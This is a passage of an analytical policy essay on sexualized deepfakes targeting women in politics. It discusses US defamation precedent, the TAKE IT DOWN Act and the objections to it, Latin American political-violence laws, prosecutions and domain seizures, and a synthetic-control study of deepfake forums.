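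American defamation law makes it harder for politicians than for other people to win a case. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is less of an obstacle to suing the maker of a sexual fake, who knows it is false. It is a large obstacle to suing the thousands of people who forward it, since many of them can say they believed it, as Hunter's own relatives did.

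*Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), by contrast, concerned material that nobody believed. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe losing his virginity to his mother. Small print called it a parody. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, ruling that a public figure cannot recover damages for such distress without proving a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The justices worried about the future of political cartoons, and their opinion praised Thomas Nast, who had drawn Victoria Woodhull as the devil.

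Someone who posts a labelled sexual deepfake of a senator will probably rely on *Falwell*. A court could distinguish the two cases because the magazine printed words about Falwell and a harmless portrait, not a realistic video of him having sex. Kugler and Pace compare sexual deepfakes to genuine intimate images, which states have banned despite free-speech challenges, and this may be the better analogy. But none of those challenges involved a labelled fake, so the outcome is hard to predict.

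### The free-speech objection

Most critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act accept that sharing sexual fakes should be illegal, and object mainly to the removal duty it places on platforms. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls non-consensual intimate imagery a serious and gendered harm, but also calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

The limits on the criminal offence do not apply to removal. A woman who requests removal does not have to show that she was harmed, and the platform gets no exemption for images of public concern. Nobody can sue a platform for removing a lawful image in good faith if the facts made the image look unlawful, but the FTC may act if the platform leaves an unlawful one up. The Act doesn't give the person who posted the image any way to appeal, and it sets no specific penalty for a dishonest request. With thousands of requests and 48 hours to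 decide, a cautious company will delete images before examining them closely. It could delete a news photograph of a topless protest or a consenting performer's own work.

Public figures make this worse, because they have more reason to want content removed and can afford staff to send the requests. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump said he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. The president also has considerable influence over the FTC, which enforces the duty. A company might therefore be quicker to remove an embarrassing picture of him than a similar picture of an opponent.

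Supporters can reply that the duty applies only to intimate images, which excludes an article about a minister's corruption or a rude cartoon of his face. A platform may also refuse an invalid request. The Act requires only reasonable compliance, so the FTC could not easily punish a company for a sensible decision to keep a news photograph. Most large platforms already restrict nudity under their own rules, so the number of lawful political images at risk is probably small. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld bans on sharing intimate images without consent. Those rulings support the criminal part of the Act, but the state laws had no comparable removal duty.

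In an audit by Li and colleagues, X removed the images reported under copyright law but not those reported as non-consensual nudity. This is the best available argument for a legal duty to remove such images, since voluntary rules achieved nothing. But X acted so quickly on every copyright notice that it is unlikely to have looked closely at each one, and it may treat requests made under a legal duty the same way.

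The objection seems right that safeguards are missing, but its claim about political censorship seems overstated. Congress could add an appeal for the person who posted the image and a penalty for false requests without weakening the duty much. Britain already has some safeguards. Companies can refuse reports they consider mistaken, and users whose posts are removed can complain under the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) adds that ministers may later demand more evidence from people who report images, to balance quick protection for victims against fairness to services and other users.

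Several of the Act's likely critics prefer the DEFIANCE Act because it would target individuals rather than platforms. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed an earlier version, saying it would have little effect on valuable speech. The digital rights group Fight for the Future says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill protects victims without compromising internet freedom. Senator Cynthia Lummis disagreed in 2024, warning that platforms making good-faith efforts could face a flood of lawsuits. Suing an individual avoids the risk of careless mass removal, but it takes months or years, and a candidate with a fake circulating before polling day needs the picture removed quickly. The two approaches serve different purposes, so a country could reasonably have both.

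### Treating the abuse as an attack on political rights

Several Latin American countries have laws that focus on whether someone is trying to stop a woman from holding office. Bolivia passed the first such law, Law 243, in May 2012, two months after the murder of Juana Quispe, a councillor whose colleagues had pressed her to resign. The law covers pressure, threats and violence against women candidates and office-holders. The acts it lists include revealing a woman's private information to damage her dignity and force her to give up her post. Political harassment carries two to five years in prison, and physical or psychological violence three to eight. Anyone can report an offence.

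Brazil's Law 14,192 of 2021 makes it a crime to harass, humiliate, persecute or threaten a woman candidate or office-holder by any means. The offender must show contempt for her or discriminate against her because of her sex, colour, race or ethnicity, and must intend to obstruct her campaign or her work in office. The penalty is one to four years in prison and a fine. Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024.

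Mexico's April 2020 reforms define political violence against women in particular detail. The definition includes sharing images or private information about a woman candidate or office-holder to discredit her and cast doubt on her political ability, on the basis of gender stereotypes. It also includes defaming or insulting her on the same basis, even without an image.

These laws come much closer than the others to covering all sexualized disinformation. They apply whether the maker used AI, ordinary editing or a false caption, and an invented story about how a woman got her seat may count even without an image. The offence also recognises that voters lose something when a representative gives up. But having to prove a political purpose or a gender stereotype can make a case harder. A man who faked a sexual image of a councillor for his own amusement might escape Brazil's law, although he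 would be guilty under England's. Journalists and activists are mostly not covered unless they hold or seek office.

They also raise a stronger free-speech objection than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, because they punish words about politicians. In 2025 Mexico's electoral tribunal ordered a private citizen to apologise on X every day for 30 days over a post suggesting that a congresswoman owed her candidacy to her husband. Such claims are an old and often unfair form of sexual slander, but voters also need to be able to allege nepotism, and a law broad enough to cover a modern libelle will sometimes punish those allegations too.

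## Enforcement and its measured effects

In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent them nude images of themselves, some real and some made with AI, and sent one woman's co-workers a fake pornographic video of her. None of the women was a public figure. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, so losing access to any one of them would hardly have hindered him.

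A federal judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Little of that sentence can be due to the Take It Down Act, which allows at most two years for publishing a fake of an adult. The Act took effect on 19 May 2025, so it could cover only the last few weeks of his campaign. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting children.

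Court Watch, a publication that follows court filings, had found three successful federal prosecutions by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against a man who makes fake sexual images of one ex-girlfriend or colleague. Prosecutors with limited time will choose the defendants with the most victims, so they are more likely to pass over a case in which one stranger smears a candidate with one clip.

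In May 2026 the FBI arrested two men whom federal prosecutors in New York accuse of posting thousands of fake sexual images and videos. The alleged victims include elected officials. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, attributes at least 360 albums to one man, depicting about 90 women and viewed millions of times, and about 113 albums to the other. These counts include only albums posted since the Act took effect. If the allegations are true, both men kept posting for a year after doing so became a federal crime.

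By contrast, police have named no suspect over the videos of Rana Ayyub and Cara Hunter.

### Regulators and civil penalties

In September 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women on what was then the best-known site for such material. The online safety regulator had first sent him a removal notice. He replied that it meant nothing to him because he was not a resident of Australia, and the court later fined him for contempt when he disobeyed its orders. The penalty was large for an individual, but it came almost two years after the regulator went to court, so a woman could not rely on such a case to clear her name during an election campaign.

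Regulators moved much faster against X over Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026, two weeks after X launched the feature for altering photographs, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. Both wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risks. Opening an investigation does not establish whether X broke the law. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X introduced its technical blocks on 14 January, and pressure from regulators probably helped, though the public outcry came in the same fortnight and may have mattered as much. X's blocks were incomplete, since Fontana and colleagues still found Grok producing sexualized pictures of politicians in February and March.

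Ofcom has fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that the company, which is registered in the United States, has challenged the action. A fine has little effect if the company has no British assets and is willing to lose British visitors.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the 48-hour takedown duty in May 2026 and opened a complaints website. A woman can complain there if a platform ignores a valid request or offers no way to make one. If her request was ignored, she has by then found the image, reported it and waited two days. Even a heavy fine would come too late to help her, but it might make the platform respond faster to later requests.

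### Seizing sites

Police and prosecutors have reached far more victims by targeting sites. In June 2026 the US government seized two web domains, the first seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, lists heads of state, legislators, government officials and journalists among the women depicted. It reports hundreds of thousands of fakes, while the Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* mentions only thousands.

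Italian police had told American investigators about the site. The Americans gathered evidence and sent it to France through the Budapest Convention, a treaty that lets countries share evidence of cybercrime. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June. This single investigation covered every woman on the site, including those who did not know they were there, but it required police from three countries. CyberScoop concluded that people who make this material rely on infrastructure spread across several countries to evade the police.

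In September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more domains. According to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026), the sites sold or published fakes of about 1,200 people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures, including politicians. The office calls this the largest known seizure of its kind, apparently by number of sites, since it gives no number of images. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reported that the investigation began with one woman's complaint and that Bragg had charged nobody. Under the state law behind the seizures, the offence is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

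Seizing a domain stops people from reaching a site at its old address, but it doesn't delete the files. An owner who still has them can publish them at another address, and search engines may go on listing the old pages for months. Bragg's office says it will watch for the 12 sites to reappear. The arrest in France probably makes the June site less likely to return, because an owner who remains free and anonymous can start again. Bragg acknowledged that many more such sites are still running.

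San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed a civil lawsuit against the operators of 16 nudifier sites in August 2024. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) shows that the number of sites targeted had risen to 22 by February 2026. Ten sites had shut down by June 2025. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Other operators may regard that payment as a business cost in a trade estimated at $36 million, but the permanent ban is harder to absorb.

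### Three forums after a law and a closure

Counting closed sites is much easier than finding out whether fewer fakes circulate afterwards. The best attempt to find out is a February 2026 study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later, the large site on which Rotondo had posted shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The events were too close together for the researchers to separate their effects, so they treated them as one shock.

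The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, from three forums that host sexual material: 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. Each forum has sections for sexual deepfakes or AI-made material alongside sections for other pornography. On 4chan they used the adult requests board, where they read the text of 1,000 opening posts and judged that 86 per cent asked for a sexual fake, mostly of private individuals such as wives and classmates.

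The researchers built a synthetic control because a forum may be growing anyway, which would make a simple comparison of posts before and after April misleading. For each deepfake section, they searched for a weighted mixture of the forum's other sections that had followed the same ups and downs before 28 April. They assumed that the two would have kept moving together without the shock, and treated any later gap between them as its effect.

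To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for each ordinary section, as though the law had targeted it. They ranked the sections by how much worse the mixture matched after April than before. If the shock had no effect, a deepfake section would be no more likely than any other to rank first.

| Section | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
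| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no lasting fall in deepfake activity on any of the three forums. Website A matters most for women in public life, because its rules limit fakes to adults who are well known in some way. The extra 737 posts a week there equal about half the section's average weekly total. On Website B, users posted more under the "AI-generated" label, while changes under "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were within the normal range. Some users may just have switched labels.

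The 4chan result is weaker than it looks, because with only ten sections to rank, a given section would come first by chance one time in ten, and the usual threshold is one in twenty. An incident had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote.

### Whether posters moved or the forums grew

The researchers interpret the results mainly as displacement, with people moving from the closed site to others. There are precedents for this. The site that closed in 2025 had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. Also in 2018, Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Within months there were more advertisements, and sites outside American jurisdiction had more visitors.

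However, displacement explains only part of what happened on Website A. Activity there began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The break became much sharper when the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. They suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. But a coming law against deepfakes would be an odd reason to post more of them, unless users were moving from a site they expected to close.

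The increase on Website A is also hard to explain by users simply moving there from the closed site. That site gathered 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so even if all its posters had moved, they would not have produced 737 extra posts a week at that rate. The site may have been much busier in its last months, but ordinary growth on Website A seems at least as likely an explanation. Better AI tools would raise activity in a deepfake section but not in the other sections, with or without a law, and a synthetic control built from those other sections cannot account for this growth.

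Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go too far when they write that the Act's passage "caused" increases on Website B and 4chan, since they admit elsewhere that they cannot rule out other causes. Their results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not shrink these forums within five months, but much weaker evidence that either event made them grow.

The study ended before most enforcement began. By September 2025 nobody had been convicted and no government had seized a domain under the Act, and the takedown duty was still eight months away. The study could therefore test the effects of passing a law and of one large site disappearing, but not the effect of people seeing others go to prison.

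The results also cannot show how Facebook or X will respond, because a takedown duty has the least effect on forums like the ones chosen. Website A appears to ignore every removal request, and its records suggest that its infrastructure is in Belize. On 4chan, most posts disappear within days, usually before anyone could process a request.

Like the site audits, the study misses fakes that people share on WhatsApp or keep on their own computers. It would therefore not detect the law deterring a man from making fakes of his local councillor for a group chat, or forum users moving into private groups to avoid prosecution. It also does not measure how many people viewed each post or how many women it depicted, and one post on Website B can contain thousands of pictures.

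### Why cases stall

Police often cannot identify who made a fake. Chiu's office identified the people behind the San Francisco sites partly by asking the search and payment companies that served them, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. That method works when the maker runs a business, but someone who makes one fake for free and sends it through an encrypted app leaves no payments to trace.

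Even when investigators know where a site is, its owner, server and victims may be in different countries. The June seizure shows that investigators can overcome this, but police are unlikely to organise an international operation when the victim is a single councillor.

Many cases also depend on a victim's complaint, which Italian law usually requires and the law in Manhattan does not. This works poorly for women in politics, because they can't report pages they haven't seen, and many who have seen one don't want their names linked to it in a police file.

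Advertisements for nudifiers should give investigators another lead, because EU law requires large platforms to publish who paid for each advertisement. Working with Indicator, Shultz's research group found thousands of nudifier advertisements on Facebook with fictitious or unverifiable payer details. In advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan, however, the details looked genuine, and most payers were based in Southeast Asia. Shultz thinks either Meta chose not to comply properly in Europe or the rules in Singapore and Taiwan are easier to enforce. Under either explanation, many of these advertisers could evidently give a real name when they had to.

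### Makers or suppliers

Governments can try to punish the people who make and share fakes, or they can act on the companies the trade depends on. Ding and colleagues identify eleven kinds of technology involved, including training data, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, hosting services and payment processors. They argue that acting on one image or app at a time is an endless chase, because another soon appears.

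Punishing individuals holds the person who chose to make the picture responsible, and a criminal court has to test the evidence before punishing them. A conviction also puts it on record that the image was fake, which may help the woman's reputation. Only prosecution reaches people who put a false caption on an existing clip or forward a fake to everyone in a constituency, because neither act requires an app store or payment firm. But prosecutors have won only a handful of cases, while the three forums alone add thousands of posts a week.

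Suppliers are fewer and easier to find, and they have more to lose. The large deepfake site ran for about seven years and closed when one provider withdrew. In August 2025, US attorneys general made a similar case in letters to search and payment companies, according to the Alaska Department of Law. They pointed out that search engines already restrict results for searches on how to build a bomb, and asked them to do the same for deepfake tools. They wanted payment companies to drop sellers connected with such tools. Shultz would require platforms to accept advertisements only from verified businesses in the countries where the advertisements run, and wants app stores and hosts to judge an app by how it is used, not by how its developer describes it. Bragg also called the companies that host the material a sensible place to begin.

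Opponents have two good objections. First, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that some services move to cryptocurrency or obscure advertising networks when the usual companies drop them. Second, many forum users make fakes for one another for free, and no supplier can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded.

The other objection is that a broad ban will catch lawful speech. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps and the use of Grok for nudification but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Under pressure, cautious payment companies may also drop lawful adult performers along with the nudifiers, with no court to correct the mistake.

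Which approach would protect a politician better depends on who is likely to attack her. The regulars on Website A know where to find tools and will probably get around any restriction, so for them the threat of prosecution has to be the main deterrent. But a man who is annoyed with his local councillor and sees an advertisement for a nudifier might never make a fake if the advertisement and the app were gone. Nobody has measured how many fakes begin this way. The forum study is not evidence against acting on suppliers in his case, because people like him may never post on a forum.
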